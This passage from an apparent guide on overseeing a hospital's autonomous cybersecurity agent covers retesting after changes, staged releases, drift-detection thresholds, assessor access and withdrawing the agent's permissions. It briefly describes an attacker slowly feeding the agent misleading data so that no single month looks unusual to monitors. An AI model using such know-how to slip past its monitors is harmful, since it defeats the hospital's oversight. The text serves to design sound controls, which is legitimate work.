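General rules on cybersecurity, buying equipment and the law of war still apply, but none of the rules in the table lists specific tests for a hospital to demand for an agent that can disconnect its computers. For now, the hospital has to write those tests into its contract with the vendor.

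### When to test again

Directive 3000.09 lists five kinds of change that can require a new senior review of a weapon. They also work for the hospital:

| What changes | Example at the hospital | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithms | The vendor retrains or replaces the model | All the tests of the agent's decisions; the proof of the gate still holds if the gate is the same |
| The mission | The agent may now install patches | A new assurance case for patching |
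| The environment | The hospital joins its network to a clinic's | The check of the network plan, and a period alongside analysts |
| The targets | The agent may now isolate tablets as well as workstations | Attacks on tablets, and trials of undoing an isolation |
| The opponent's methods | Attackers adopt a new technique | Attacks by outside testers who use it |

The directive requires a new review only if a change is substantial enough to fall outside the original approval, so someone has to judge how substantial it is. A vendor has an interest in calling a change small. Under the July instruction, developers and testers recommend whether to test again, and a separate official decides. A hospital can do the same by letting the vendor recommend and its own assessor decide. The decision should depend on whether the change can alter what the system does, regardless of whether the vendor calls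 it code, data or settings.

Full tests after every change would be too slow. If they take three weeks and the vendor updates the model every month, each version will be out of date soon after the hospital approves it. A new content file might need only an hour of automatic tests on a few hundred saved cases, followed by a staged release. A new model would need the full tests, and the hospital would keep using the old version while they run. If the old version has a dangerous flaw, the hospital could install the new one early and have it ask before acting until the tests are finished.

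The staged release trades speed for safety. Suppose a new file goes to 20 of the hospital's workstations, then to 300 two hours later, and to the rest four hours after that. Most machines go without the new protection for six hours. During a fast-moving attack, the hospital could cut each wait to ten minutes, but it shouldn't skip the first group, because a fault like CrowdStrike's would show up there.

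If customers can choose when to install updates, each is safer going last, but if they all wait, nobody finds the faults early. The vendor therefore needs to install each update on a group of its own machines first, and perhaps offer a discount to customers who volunteer to go next.

### Noticing gradual change

An agent can also get worse when nobody has changed it, because the network around it changes. Engineers call this drift. One sign is a rise in mistakes. The agent's 12 mistakes in 90 days work out at four a month, and the hospital could investigate whenever the monthly count reaches a limit. If the mistakes are independent of one another, two possible limits would work like this:

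| Limit | False alarms if nothing has changed | Chance of an alarm each month if the mistakes double |
|---|---|---|
| 8 a month | About one every 20 months | 55% |
| 10 a month | About one every 10 years | 28% |

The lower limit is better here, because one unnecessary investigation every 20 months is a small burden. Even with that limit, the hospital has a 45% chance of missing a doubling in its first month. A larger hospital with more isolations would notice it sooner.

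The hospital should compare each month with the original 90 days as well as with the month before. An attacker who feeds the agent slightly misleading data for a year could change its behaviour without any month looking unusual compared with the previous one.

Counting mistakes also can't reveal attacks the agent missed. A fall in isolations could mean that the network is safer or that the agent has stopped recognising intruders. The hospital can tell the difference by running a few staged attacks every month. It can also track the share of alerts that come from programs that weren't on the network during the original tests. If that share grows from 2% to 30%, the original results provide little evidence of how well the agent handles its current alerts, even if nobody has noticed a mistake.

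### Access for assessors and the power to withdraw

CrowdStrike chose and hired its own outside reviewers after the failure. Their work may be thorough, but a buyer can't rely on a vendor to arrange a review before something fails. The contract should let the hospital's assessor test the exact version in use, including its current content files and settings, and should give the assessor the decision records and older versions needed to investigate an incident. The vendor should not choose the attacks used in the tests or be able to stop the assessor from reporting failures to other customers.

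Vendors can fairly object that a detailed report of a failure could help attackers. The assessor could tell the vendor first and tell other customers after an agreed period, such as 90 days, or sooner if attackers are already exploiting the fault.

Access is useful only if someone has time to use it. If five vendors each send a new model every quarter, and each model takes three weeks to test fully, the hospital needs 60 weeks of testing a year. It would have to share assessors with other hospitals or buy fewer products.

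Someone must be able to withdraw the approval, and that person should not be the one who bought the system. It should be possible to withdraw approval for some actions and keep it for others. If new workstation software invalidates the evidence about the agent's mistakes, for example, the hospital can move "isolate an office workstation" back to "ask first" and let the agent keep scanning machines and quarantining files. The approval should also have an end date, such as a year after the last full test, so that the agent loses its authority if nobody renews the evidence.

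Withdrawal is harder in missile defence. If a ship's captain loses confidence in a gun's new software while missiles may be on their way, switching the gun off could be more dangerous than leaving it on. So the ship needs the previous software on board and a crew that has practised going back to it. A hospital can practise withdrawal along with the stop control, by moving one permission back to "ask first" for one night shift and seeing whether its analysts can handle the extra requests.
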